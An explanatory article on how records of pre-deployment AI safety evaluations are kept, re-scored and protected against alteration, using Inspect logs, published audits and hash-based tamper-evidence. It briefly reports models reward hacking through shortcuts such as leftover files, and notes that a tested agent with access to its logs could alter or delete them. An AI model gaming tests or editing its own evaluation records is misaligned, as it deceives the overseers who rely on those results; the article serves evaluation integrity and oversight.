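# Storing, re-scoring and reporting the records of pre-deployment AI safety evaluations

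## From a test run to a published safety claim

In a pre-deployment safety evaluation, an AI developer or an outside body tests a model before its release to find out whether it has dangerous abilities or behaves unsafely. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, lists what it looks for: help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, harm to individuals and society, the ability to act autonomously in ways that limit human oversight, and weak safeguards. Some tests are question sets that a computer marks. In others, the model works on a task with many steps, or human experts probe it by hand. The results help the developer decide whether to release the model, and a short version normally appears in a system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards.

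An evaluation record is everything kept from a test run: the logs of what the model did, the settings, the scores, the graders' decisions and any later edits. The public rarely sees any of this, only a sentence or a number, and the numbers can change. Forlini reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) that OpenAI changed several scores for its GPT-6 Astra model around the launch. Without the record, nobody outside the company can tell whether a score changed because the company corrected an error or because it chose more flattering settings.

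### Who runs the tests

Developers do most of the testing themselves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages of a model's development and use (research on sealed-off computers, use by the company's own employees, and release to the public) and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

Government institutes also test models, some of them unreleased. The American institute, CAISI, is part of the standards agency NIST and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what the underlying model can do. The third group is independent evaluators. Two of them, METR and Apollo Research, have had access to the written reasoning of OpenAI's models since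 GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

Outside evaluators can test only what developers allow. The British institute works under voluntary agreements. In September 2026 it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release but had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. By October it was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

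There is no settled way to do any of this. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which accompanied draft guidance in January 2026, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

### One test, stage by stage

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can break into computer systems unaided. Its staff prepare 200 tasks. Each gives the model a small, isolated network and asks it to find a secret string of text on one of the machines, a format known as "capture the flag". Before starting, they write down that a success rate of 35% or more will trigger extra safeguards. (The test and its numbers are invented; the ways it can go wrong are not.)

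The staff first choose a checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). A model has many checkpoints during development, and the one sold may be later than the one tested. The staff also build a harness, the software around the model during a test: its prompts, tools, memory, retries and limits. The harness can matter as much as the model. Forlini reports that the Arc Prize Foundation measured GPT-6 Astra at 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with a particularly powerful harness and at 63% with the standard one. The token budget, which limits how many short chunks of text the model can read and write, also affects performance. In a British test of cyber skills that OpenAI cites, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the upper limit. A score therefore applies to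 a particular combination of checkpoint, harness and budget, and a developer that records only the model's trade name loses most of that information.

The model then attempts each task once, which produces 200 transcripts. Each transcript is the log of one attempt and contains the instructions, the model's output, its tool calls and what the tools returned. These logs are bulky. In the AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, agents built on nine models attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks and produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them as long as a novel. Logs can also be incomplete. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that the most common obstacle to analysing them is missing context, such as instructions, actions or outcomes that the harness never captured.

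A complete set of transcripts can still mislead if nobody knows which run it came from. Developers debug a test and try out prompts before the final run, and all of these steps produce similar-looking files. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, therefore recommends labelling each log with the purpose of its run. Without these labels, a reader cannot tell whether a reported score of 30% was the only result or the best of five.

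A scorer then turns each transcript into a verdict. The scorer can be a rule, a program, a person or a second AI model (the last two are called graders). Here it is a short program that looks for the secret string in the model's final answer, and it finds 60 successes and 140 failures. It can wrongly record either a success or a failure.

Some successes may be reward hacking, where the model gets a high score through a shortcut that does not show the ability being tested. For example, it might have found the string in a file that the task author left behind by mistake. OpenAI reports that METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers disallowed the successes that came from reward hacking. Some failures also reflect safeguards rather than a lack of skill. In the British transcripts, one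 agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that changing the parser, the part of the scoring software that picks the answer out of the model's text, can change the score of the same correctly executed run. If the developer saves the verdicts but not the version of the scorer, it can no longer explain those verdicts.

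Next, someone has to turn 200 verdicts into one number, and the same model behavior can produce different numbers depending on how the tasks are counted. Sixty successes out of 200 is 30%. If a reviewer finds that 12 of the successes were shortcuts and counts them as failures, the rate falls to 48 out of 200, or 24%. If the reviewer instead finds that 30 of the failed tasks were impossible because a file was missing, and drops them, the rate rises to 60 out of 170, a little over 35%, which is above the developer's threshold.

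Published results can also depend on the counting rule. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (Qin and Tong, 2026) re-scores the stored outcomes of AgentDojo, a test of how often attackers can subvert AI agents, under several documented rules. Under the published rule, Gemini 2.0 did better than GPT-4o-mini: 20.8% of attacks on it succeeded, compared with 27.2% for GPT-4o-mini. Under another rule, which the paper classes as disputed, the order reversed, with 32.0% for Gemini 2.0 and 19.7% for GPT-4o-mini. Claude 3.5 ranked first under both rules, so not every conclusion depended on which one was used.

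Chance also adds uncertainty. If the 200 tasks are a random sample of all such tasks, the standard error of a 30% rate is the square root of 0.3 × 0.7 / 200, or about 3.2 percentage points. The usual 95% interval then runs from roughly 24% to 36%, which includes the 35% threshold.

Comparing a result with a real threshold is rarely as simple as checking that 30 is less than 35. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model reaches the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that, given the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. No single success rate can settle whether a model fits that description, so people have to weigh several results, and their reasoning is lost unless they write it down.

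It also matters when the developer settled the rules. A decision to drop 30 broken tasks is easier to trust if the developer made it before seeing the score. The AI Security Institute tries to guard against later decisions of this kind through preregistration. It reviews and approves its experiments, scoring rules and the general form of the report before it begins work on the model.

The process ends with a sentence in the system card, such as "The model solved 30% of our cyber tasks, below the level at which we require additional safeguards." That sentence omits the number of tasks, the checkpoint, the harness, the budget and the exclusions. Actual cards can also leave out such details. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the GPT-6 Astra card does not even give the number of test items behind its internal hallucination benchmark. The claim is also published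 on a web page, which the page's owner can edit.

### Four ways of going back to a result

When people doubt the 30% figure, they talk of "redoing" or "checking" the evaluation. They may mean any of four things, each with its own requirements.

| Act | Needs the old transcripts? | Needs the old model? | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-scoring | Yes | No | New verdicts on the same attempts |
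| Rerun | No, except for comparison | Yes, the same checkpoint | New transcripts and a new score |
| Revision of a publication | Not for the edit itself, but often to justify it | Only if the correction calls for a rerun | A changed number or text |
| Outsider's own new evaluation | No | Access to a model, and to the same checkpoint if the finding is to bear on the original claim | A separate result from separate tests |

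Re-scoring applies a new or corrected scorer to the stored transcripts. In the invented test, the developer could write a better program that detects use of the leftover file and get the 24% score without running the model again. METR's reviewers did much the same by hand with GPT-5.4. Re-scoring still works years later, after the model is gone, if the transcripts contain enough detail to show the shortcut. A developer that had kept only the final answers would have 60 correct strings and no record of how the model got them.

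A rerun has the model do the tasks again. It suits faults in the run itself, such as the missing file, because re-scoring cannot show what the model would have done with a file it never had. A rerun requires the same checkpoint, which a model's name does not guarantee. The GPT-6 Astra card warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the values at launch. Even with the right checkpoint and files, the score may change. NAAIMES notes that models vary from run to run even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from their choice of words, so a rerun score of 28% does not show that 30% was a mistake.

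For this reason, Qin and Tong insist that a fresh run answers a new question. They want claim replay, which means recomputing a published conclusion from the evidence kept at the time. They tried it on 124 evaluations from one snapshot of Inspect Evals, a large public collection, and in 110 cases the evidence needed to reconstruct the historical claim was missing. Often the test's code was available but the original outputs or the graders' decisions were not, so one could run the test again but could not check the old result. The count covers a single public collection, so it provides little direct evidence about developers' private archives, which may be better or worse.

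Revising a publication means changing the number or the text that explains it. This is the easiest of the four acts because it has no technical obstacles, but on its own it is also the least informative. In the GPT-6 Astra card's change log entry for September 22, 2026, OpenAI reported revising the model's values on HealthBench, a set of health tests, to correct a misconfiguration in the earlier evaluations. OpenAI did not specify in the entry whether it re-scored old transcripts or ran the tests again, which a reader would need to know to check the correction.

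A new evaluation by an outsider uses different tasks and usually a different harness. It can show that a safety claim was too optimistic without relying on the developer's honesty about its own test, but it cannot show whether the developer computed its figure correctly. If a government institute measured 45% on its own cyber tasks, the developer's 30% could still be accurate for the 200 tasks it ran, and the dispute would then be about which set of tasks better represents the danger.

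### Why nobody is an obvious keeper of the records

The developer is best placed to keep all this material because it has the checkpoints, built the harness and usually ran the test. But it also has a stake in the result, since a score on the wrong side of a threshold can delay a product or require costly safeguards. Outside evaluators only partly offset that interest because AI companies can limit their access and do without their evaluations, as the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) notes.

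Publishing every record would remove the need to rely on the developer's word, but it would create other problems. A transcript of a successful break-in also serves as instructions for one, and transcripts of tests on biological weapons could do more harm in the same way. Publication also spoils the test. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of the data company Scale AI said that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they do well on those questions without having the general ability. Scale therefore held back the data of its new chemistry benchmark. Records may also contain trade secrets, such as how an unreleased model works and what it can do. The AI Security Institute restricts such material to named lists of staff and uses code names for the companies and for each testing exercise.

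Outside evaluators also want to keep their questions secret from developers. The institute mentions non-logging guarantees, under which a developer would agree not to log the evaluator's tests. This keeps the questions out of training data, but it also leaves the developer without its own copy if it wants to contest the result. If the evaluator loses its files, there may be no other copy.

A government archive does not guarantee public access either. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the American institute, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had been asking why since August.

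## What must be saved for a score to be recomputed

An evaluation record is useful only if someone can recompute the published score from it. Transcripts alone are not enough. The table lists eight things a record needs, using the invented test of 200 hacking tasks as an example.

| Item | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Task version | Showing which 200 tasks the model faced, and whether anyone has repaired or replaced some of them since |
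| Exact checkpoint | Tying the score to the weights on sale, or showing that it belongs to an earlier version |
| Harness and settings | Telling a weak model from one that ran out of tokens or lacked a tool |
| Full transcripts | Applying a new scorer, and finding shortcuts and refusals |
| Final state of the test environment | Checking effects that the model's answer does not reveal, such as a changed password |
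| Grader model, with its prompt and decisions | Separating the tested model's mistakes from the grader's |
| Failed and excluded attempts | Recomputing the denominator, and seeing which way the exclusions pushed the score |
| Aggregation rule | Turning 200 verdicts back into the published percentage |

The aggregation rule is easy to leave out because it seems obvious, but Qin and Tong give two examples where it decided the result. They compared published results for two models on the same 34 tasks from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated company. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the higher average partial credit (36% to 22%), but Claude Sonnet 4 fully completed more tasks (five to four). The second example compares two evaluations of GPT-4o on BBEH, a set of 23 hard reasoning tasks. The original evaluation scored higher on the ordinary average (22.8% to 22.1%), but a later reproduction scored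 higher (7.9% to 6.0%) on a version of the harmonic mean, which a few very low task scores pull down sharply. A reader who saw 22.8% and 7.9% in different places could not tell that most of the gap came from the choice of average.

### What an Inspect log contains and what it omits

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for running tests, puts most of the eight items in one file. The institute has helped CAISI, METR and Apollo Research adopt Inspect's sandboxes, the isolated environments in which a model's commands run.

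The format's reference manual, the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.log*, describes a header and a list of attempts. The header covers the whole run and includes the test's version and options, the source code, the installed software packages, the model and its settings, the limits on tokens, time and cost, the scorers, and the totals. Each attempt's entry contains the instructions, the expected answer, the conversation, the tokens used, any error, and a sequence of events such as model calls, tool calls and scores.

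The log records the task version as a commit, an identifier for one saved state of the source code. It also has a "dirty" flag, which is set if the code folder contained uncommitted changes. When the flag is set, the code that ran may differ from the commit, and the log has no field for the changes themselves. The questions are safer because each attempt's entry includes its own instructions and expected answer, which survive even if someone later edits the dataset.

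The log may not identify the checkpoint that was tested. It records the model's name and, optionally, the server's address, but both can stay the same when a provider puts new weights behind an old name. A developer testing its own model can avoid this problem by using an internal checkpoint identifier as the name.

Settings can change during a run, because Inspect lets an operator adjust some limits while the test is in progress. The log keeps the starting values and a separate list of changes with their author, time and reason, and a reader needs both. (Inspect can also export a run's settings for a rerun.)

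The best-known omission is raw model calls, the exact requests the harness sends to the model's server and the exact responses. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files*, Inspect by default keeps these only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that end in an error. The log still has the readable conversation for every call, which is enough for most re-scoring. Raw calls matter when someone suspects that the harness sent something its developer didn't intend, such as a request without the reasoning setting. If that fault began on the fiftieth call and caused no error, the default log may not show it.

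A user can switch on full logging, and the reason not to is that logs can take up several gigabytes. This is less of a problem in newer versions of Inspect, which, according to the same guide, shrink the logs of typical agent tests about tenfold, and those of long tasks by more. Inspect also lets users quickly read only the header or a short summary of each attempt. This is useful for analysis, but a developer that archived only the summaries would lose the transcripts.

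Long tool outputs can also be lost. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing*, Inspect's built-in sandboxes limit a command's output to 10 MB by default, and if the output is longer, they keep only the end and still report success. According to the institute's *inspect_ai.event*, the events that log sandbox commands hold at most 100 lines each of input and output. The tool's own entry normally still has the text that the model saw. But if a tool or scorer ran a command and passed on only part of the result, the rest may be missing from the log.

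Inspect does not automatically save the full final state of the test environment. Each entry has a "store" field for the state at the end of the attempt, but this holds data that the harness's code put there, not a copy of the sandbox's disk. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, so if the score depends on a file or database inside, the test's author has to copy it out before the sandbox disappears. The starting state can also change. Test authors often build sandboxes from images, ready-made templates that they refer to by a label, and a publisher can later attach the same label to a different image. Citing the image's digest, a fingerprint of its contents, avoids this problem.

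Inspect's log lists the scorers and their options, and each score can include the answer the scorer picked out and an explanation. The explanation is optional, so a grader that returns only "pass" or "fail" may leave no reasons in the log. If someone edits a score through Inspect's functions, the log keeps the earlier value.

Failed attempts need the most care because, by default, some are scored and others are not. The UK AI Security Institute's *Handling Errors* explains that a crashed attempt gets no score, while a refusal by the model is treated as ordinary output and sent to the scorer. If the developer lets the run continue after crashes, and 20 of 200 attempts crash and 60 succeed, the success rate is 60 out of 180 (33%) instead of 60 out of 200 (30%). Retries can also change the result. If a bug affects only certain kinds of task, those tasks get extra chances and may succeed more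 often than the rest, so the guide advises comparing retried attempts with the others.

Inspect's command for running many tests as a batch retries failed runs up to ten times by default. Once a test succeeds, the command deletes the logs of that test's failed runs unless the user has told it not to, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Eval Sets*. The new log reuses attempts that had already finished, so the score may be unaffected, but a reader can no longer see how often the run failed or why. Logs of runs that crashed outright survive. For those runs, Inspect keeps finished attempts that had not yet reached the log in a temporary database for three days.

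The log records only part of the aggregation rule. It has each metric's name and options, but the code that computes the metric is in an installed package or the test's own source file. If a custom metric's source file is gone, Inspect cannot recompute the metric. Test authors can also declare which number is the headline result. If they don't, Inspect uses the first metric of the first score, so the order of the scorers can determine which result readers treat as the main one.

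All of these defaults may change. The UK AI Security Institute released version 0.3.286 on October 28, 2026, with several changes that break older code. The list of package versions in the header is worth keeping so that a reader knows which version's behavior to look up.

### What the transcripts add to a pass rate

The UK AI Security Institute's study of 6,390 transcripts, produced with Inspect, shows what a developer would lose by keeping only verdicts. The study covered nine models from two unnamed developers, and each model attempted every hacking task ten times. Newer models solved more tasks, and the newest model from each developer solved 55% of them at least once. Institute staff then read a selection of failed attempts, used programs to count features of the transcripts, and had another model label some of the messages.

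About 30% of the transcripts from one model, B4, were unusually long. In these, 95% of its messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually sent them through the tool meant for submitting the secret string, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The pass rate counts each of these attempts as a failure. The institute concluded that it could not say whether B4 was able to solve tasks it had never really tried. Mistaking refusal for inability is dangerous in a safety evaluation because the model may still be able to do the task if someone gets past the refusal.

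The AI Security Institute's short summary of the study leaves out B4's refusals. It also attributes the 10% refusal rate and the 30% rate of policy-violation alerts to two different agents, but in the full study both rates belong to one model, B5.

Three other models, B1, B2 and B3, often gave up on ten tasks that no model solved. Between 20% and 60% of their messages declared the task impossible, asked for more information or told the user what to do. They also called a tool in fewer than three-quarters of their messages, although the harness was designed for a call in every message. The institute thinks different prompts might raise that rate, in which case some of the failures would be due more to the harness than to the model.

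The settings alone could also be misleading. The institute had set reasoning to "high" for every model that offered it, but the token counts showed that A3 and A4 hardly used it. Without those counts, the record would have suggested that both models reasoned heavily.

The study is limited because the staff had no fixed protocol for reading transcripts, the labelling model was given only a subset of them, and the institute assumed the model's labels were accurate. The study establishes that some pass rates were misleading, but not by how much, because it does not show how many failures would have become successes with better prompts.

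### Why working code is not enough

Published code lets anyone rerun a test, but it does not recover the outputs behind the original claim. Qin and Tong's census of Inspect Evals therefore depended on what had survived from the original runs.

Qin and Tong started from one commit of the collection, which the UK institute founded with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. That commit contained 129 candidates. They set aside AgentDojo, which they had already audited, and four others that depended on files whose contents could change. For each of the remaining 124, they searched the repository, the associated paper, the documentation and any linked files for what they would need to recompute a published claim. They found enough for 14.

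Ten of the 124 were a random draw, two from each of five categories, and three of those ten succeeded. The other 114 went through the main review, in which Qin and Tong checked the evidence before looking at outcomes. Eleven succeeded and 103 failed, for these reasons:

| First thing missing | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Evidence not bound: nothing tied the surviving source files and results to each other | 47 |
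| Comparative observations: no saved outputs from the compared systems on the same tasks | 35 |
| Judge traces: the grader's identity, the responses it read and its decisions did not survive together | 9 |
| A clear definition of what the score measured | 8 |
| A rule for missing results | 2 |
| A single identifiable claim | 1 |
| The final state of the test environment | 1 |

In the largest group, some of the material may well exist. A repository might have a scorer and a README might have a table of results, but if nothing shows which version of the scorer produced the table, applying the current version proves little about those results.

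The smaller numbers are probably too low because Qin and Tong checked for evidence in a fixed order and counted only the first gap in each evaluation. An evaluation among the 47 could therefore also lack its grader's decisions. In the random draw, missing grader decisions and missing final states account for four of the seven failures, though seven cases are too few to estimate a rate.

Inspect's log format can hold most of what was missing, including the outputs, the expected answers and the scores, but the logs are useful only if somebody keeps and publishes them. Even a complete log does not show which sentence in the paper it supports, or which attempts and counting rule the authors used for that sentence. Qin and Tong want authors to publish this information with each claim.

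The census covers only what an outsider could check, so it does not show what test authors or AI developers keep privately. Qin and Tong treat any public file they overlooked as an error to correct. The census also does not show that better publishing rules would have closed the gaps, and Qin and Tong propose a separate trial to test that.

### Grading an incomplete record

A record can be partly complete, though the census sorts evaluations into only two groups. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) tries to measure how fully someone could reconstruct an AI agent's decision from the record. A program checks a log for twelve items, including the scope of the tasks, the exact model version, the harness, the raw messages, the scorer, and errors and retries. Each item earns 1 point if present, 0.5 if partly present and 0 if missing, and the score is the average.

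Solozobov applied the program to four logs. Two public logs, one of a coding agent and one of a web-research agent, each scored 0.458. A real Inspect log of a run with a mock model scored 0.667. An artificial log that Solozobov built as a well-documented example scored 0.833. None reached the program's top rating, which means that a log is sufficient for a named decision.

The two public logs have the same score but different gaps. The coding log does not identify a scorer, while the web-research log has a scorer's verdict but incomplete messages and tool calls. All three real logs, which come from separate sources, name a model but do not give its exact version. Inspect's model field has the same weakness.

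This measurement is very limited, though. The range from 0.458 to 0.833 comes from four files, one of them artificial, and Solozobov ran no new tests. One person chose the twelve items, and nobody else has checked whether they are the right ones. The program also gives credit for two of them, the purpose of the evaluation and a statement of remaining uncertainty, based on information outside the log. The public logs came from people who had never offered them as evidence for a safety claim, so a low score is not a criticism of those people.

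The average is also a poor summary, because a record with no information about its grader loses at most one-twelfth of the score, even if the published claim depends entirely on that grader. Solozobov's design for a later version would instead report the weakest item that the claim needs. This is better because extensive logs of tool calls cannot make up for missing verdicts. Either way, the method checks only whether evidence is present, not whether the test is good.

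### A minimum record for three kinds of claim

A record does not always need to be complete. Qin and Tong recommend keeping only the material needed to settle the particular claim. For the two GPT-4o evaluations, they had no transcripts, only rounded accuracies for 23 tasks and the number of questions in each task. From these they worked out exactly how many answers had been marked correct and recomputed every average, but they could not check whether the marking was right.

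The table applies this idea to three common claims. All of them also need the checkpoint, the task version, and the harness and settings.

| Claim | Minimum record |
|---|---|
| Exact score: "The model solved 30% of the tasks" | The verdict on every attempt, listed by task; the scorer's version and, for a grader model, its prompt and each decision; every failed or excluded attempt, with the reason; the aggregation rule, including rounding |
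| Ranking: "Model A did better than model B" | Both models' verdicts on the same tasks; any difference in harness, budget or scorer; the missing attempts on each side; the aggregation rule |
| Threshold crossing: "The model stayed below 35%" | The threshold and counting rule, with evidence that they date from before the test; the numbers of successes, failures and exclusions; transcripts of any failures that could change the answer |

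With these records, a reader can recompute the claim from the original verdicts. To challenge the verdicts, the reader needs the full transcripts, and also the final state of the environment if the scorer used it.

Ranking two models can require less than computing their exact scores. If the same fault lowers both scores by a similar amount, the order may still be right even though both percentages are wrong. But the results must be compared task by task. If model A crashed on the 20 hardest tasks and model B did not, the overall percentages would not show that the models were effectively given different tests.

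When the claim is that a score is below a threshold, the amount of evidence needed to check it depends on the margin. In the invented test, the model solved 60 of 200 tasks, and the threshold is 35%, or 70 tasks. The claim still holds if up to nine recorded failures should have been successes, since 69 out of 200 is 34.5%, but a tenth would bring the score to the threshold. It also holds if the developer drops up to 28 failed tasks as broken, but not 29, because 60 out of 171 is just over 35%. Ten mistakes among 140 failures are quite possible, so the developer needs to keep the transcripts of the failures.

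The totals might not be enough even if the model had solved only ten tasks. In that case, 59 of the failures could be wrong without changing the conclusion, but a model that refused in about 30% of its attempts, as B4 did in the British study, would have refused around 60 of the 200 tasks. If it could have solved all of those, it would have reached the threshold.

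## Protecting stored records from alteration and loss

A developer can save everything a claim depends on and still be unable to support the claim a year later, because files get lost or changed. The most common cause is overwriting. For example, someone reruns the 200 hacking tasks and the new logs replace the old ones. Files also disappear when staff leave or a team changes its tools. By default, Inspect writes logs to a subfolder of the user's working folder, which may be on one employee's laptop.

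A very small deliberate change can move a score across a threshold. Suppose the model had solved 75 of the 200 tasks, or 37.5%. Changing six of those successes to failures would lower the score to 34.5%, just under the 35% threshold. Deleting an inconvenient run and keeping a better one can have the same effect without editing any record. A tested agent that can reach its own logs could also change or delete them.

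Careful reading is an unreliable way to detect altered records. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made one change to each of 115 records of AI agents' work and asked readers whether anyone had altered them. One AI model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the untouched ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also flagged 42% of the untouched ones. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the untouched ones.

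### What ordinary tools leave open

Inspect stores its history of score edits inside the log file, so anyone with write access to that file can change the transcript or the history itself and overwrite the original. The UK AI Security Institute's guide to log files includes the few lines of code needed to edit a log and save it, since correcting logs is a normal part of the work.

Inspect's other functions have similar gaps. According to the UK AI Security Institute's reference manual, Inspect stores who marked an attempt as invalid and when, but the function that removes the mark takes neither as input. For logs on Amazon's S3 storage service, a user can tell Inspect to save a file only if nobody has changed it since a given version. This prevents colleagues from accidentally overwriting each other's work, but someone with the latest version can still deliberately alter the file. Inspect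 can also store logs in Hugging Face's storage buckets. The guide warns that the buckets' contents are "mutable" and advises giving shared runs a unique folder name.

These features suit a team whose members trust each other, but they give an outsider little reason to trust the file. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), which proposes a common format for testing AI agents, has the same limitation. Its current release produces unsigned files that anyone handling them could edit, though its developers plan to add hashes and signatures.

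*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks protection on a four-level scale: none, append-only (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash-chained and signed. Only two of the agent safety and auditing approaches it surveyed offered any cryptographic or tamper-evident protection. Dai and colleagues used an AI model to examine the code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had an append-only log, and one of those had a checksum. A second model agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts, but no human checked this particular finding.

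### From locked storage to a second copy

Write-once storage keeps a file from being changed or deleted until a set date. This prevents accidental overwriting and makes undetected editing much harder. Its weakness is that an administrator may be able to shorten the period or close the account.

Separate access rights limit what any one person can do to the records. In the invented test, the staff who ran the tasks could add transcripts but not change them. The staff who scored could read the transcripts and write verdicts to separate files. Only an archivist, who had no stake in the result, could delete anything. The same idea works for software. Dai and colleagues kept an outside log in 84 of their runs. The harness could not write to this log, and it could reach the model only through the program that kept the log.

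A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters whatever the file's size, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different result. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. In a hash commitment, the developer might publish the hash of a transcript in March and release the transcript in September, when anyone can recompute the hash and check whether the file has changed. This works only if the hash is kept where someone who edits the file can't change it, because otherwise they could replace it with the hash of the edited file.

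A hash depends on a file's exact bytes, so a check can fail even when the content that matters is intact. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) describes a check that failed because Windows and the code archive marked the ends of lines differently. The model's answers were intact, and Bronder recovered the scores from them. Converting old Inspect logs to the newer, smaller format also changes their hashes, so a developer that converts its archive needs to keep the originals to have files that still match what it published.

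In a hash chain, each entry in a log includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits entry 50, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 51. The owner of the log can hide the edit by recomputing every entry from 51 onwards, so somebody else needs a copy of the latest hash.

A digital signature shows who vouched for a file. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Signing need not add much delay. Nian and colleagues cite a system that checks each of an agent's tool calls against a set of rules, then signs and chains the record. These steps added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. However, a signature does not prevent the holder of the key from signing a false file, or from signing a new version with an old date.

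Trusted timestamps guard against backdating. The developer sends a hash of the transcript to an independent service, which signs the hash together with the current time and never sees the transcript itself. The timestamp proves that the transcript existed by then, but not that it was the only version. A developer could timestamp two versions and later produce whichever one suited it.

A public append-only log makes this harder because everyone can see both entries. The usual model is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends a log of this kind for AI-assisted decisions on grants, with proofs that each new version of the log still contains every earlier entry. Who runs the log also matters. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that Amazon's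 CloudTrail service protects its logs with hashes but requires users to trust Amazon, which doesn't help if Amazon is a party to the dispute.

None of these methods can recover a lost file. Recovery requires a copy, preferably held by a second organisation that the first can't instruct to delete it. Comparing the copy with the original can also reveal changes. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 model calls and found that every one matched their outside log exactly. This check is weaker evidence when a developer tests its own model, because the developer is then also the provider. It is more useful when an outside evaluator runs the evaluation on the developer's servers, unless the developer has promised not to log the calls.

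### Proving that one transcript belongs to the set

With a hash tree, or Merkle tree, the developer can publish one hash for the whole set of transcripts instead of a separate hash for each. For eight transcripts, the developer computes the hashes h1 to h8. It then joins them in pairs and hashes each pair, so that h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 together. It repeats this until one hash, the root, remains.

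```
                    root
          h1234               h5678
      h12       h34       h56       h78
    h1   h2   h3   h4   h5   h6   h7   h8
```

The developer publishes the root, perhaps in the system card. Suppose an auditor later receives transcript 3 and wants to know whether it belongs to the published set. The developer also hands over three "sibling" hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor then does the following:

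1. Hash transcript 3 to get h3.
2. Combine h3 with h4 and hash them to get h34.
3. Combine h12 with h34 and hash them to get h1234.
4. Combine h1234 with h5678 and hash them to get the root.

If the result matches the published root, transcript 3 was in the set, since changing even one character of it would give a different result. The auditor can check this without seeing the other seven transcripts, which is useful when they contain working instructions for a break-in.

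The proof grows slowly because each additional sibling hash doubles the number of transcripts the tree can hold. A tree of 8 transcripts needs 3 hashes, and the 200 transcripts in the invented test need 8. A set of 6,400, about the size of the British study, needs 13, since 2¹² is 4,096 and 2¹³ is 8,192. Thirteen SHA-256 hashes take up 416 bytes.

A hash tree also tolerates missing files better than a hash chain. *MemMark* (2026), a proposal for tracing changes to an AI agent's memory, stores each entry's sibling hashes with the entry when it seals the log. Anyone can then check a surviving entry against the signed root, even if other entries are missing.

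### Why the hash needs a random secret

Anyone who guesses a file's contents can use its hash to confirm the guess, even though the hash does not reveal the contents directly. Suppose the developer publishes the hash of the sentence "The model solved 60 of 200 tasks" before it is ready to announce the result. There are only 201 possible scores, so anyone who can guess the wording can hash all 201 sentences and find the match in well under a second.

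The tree has the same weakness. In the example, the auditor who received transcript 3 also received h4, the hash of transcript 4. A long transcript is practically impossible to guess, but one in which the model immediately refused with a stock phrase might be guessable. A file that contains only a task number and "pass" or "fail" is even easier to guess.

The usual remedy is to add a long random value, called a nonce, to the content before hashing it. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a proposal for valuing AI training data, explains that the nonce hides the content and the strength of the hash function stops the publisher from switching to different content later. The developer opens the commitment by revealing both the content and the nonce.

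Each transcript needs its own nonce, because revealing a shared one would expose the other transcripts to guessing. The developer has to keep the nonces as carefully as the transcripts, since it can't open the commitment without them. The nonces also have to be random. Bronder committed to a secret random seed before one experiment and later found that a software fault had set it to 32 zero bytes, which anyone could have guessed. Connection failures had already stopped that run, and Bronder closed it and registered a new one with a new seed.

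### What a hash commitment cannot show

A valid commitment shows that a file has not changed since the developer committed to it, but not that its contents were true. Dai and colleagues tested this by making aider, a coding agent's harness, write false records protected by a hash chain. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it recorded a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

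Records can also be incomplete without anyone being dishonest. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, the research tool SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither it nor the rejection. Replies went missing for this or a similar reason in 19 of the 28 SWE-agent runs in one part of the study. A hash made afterwards would not have revealed that they were missing.

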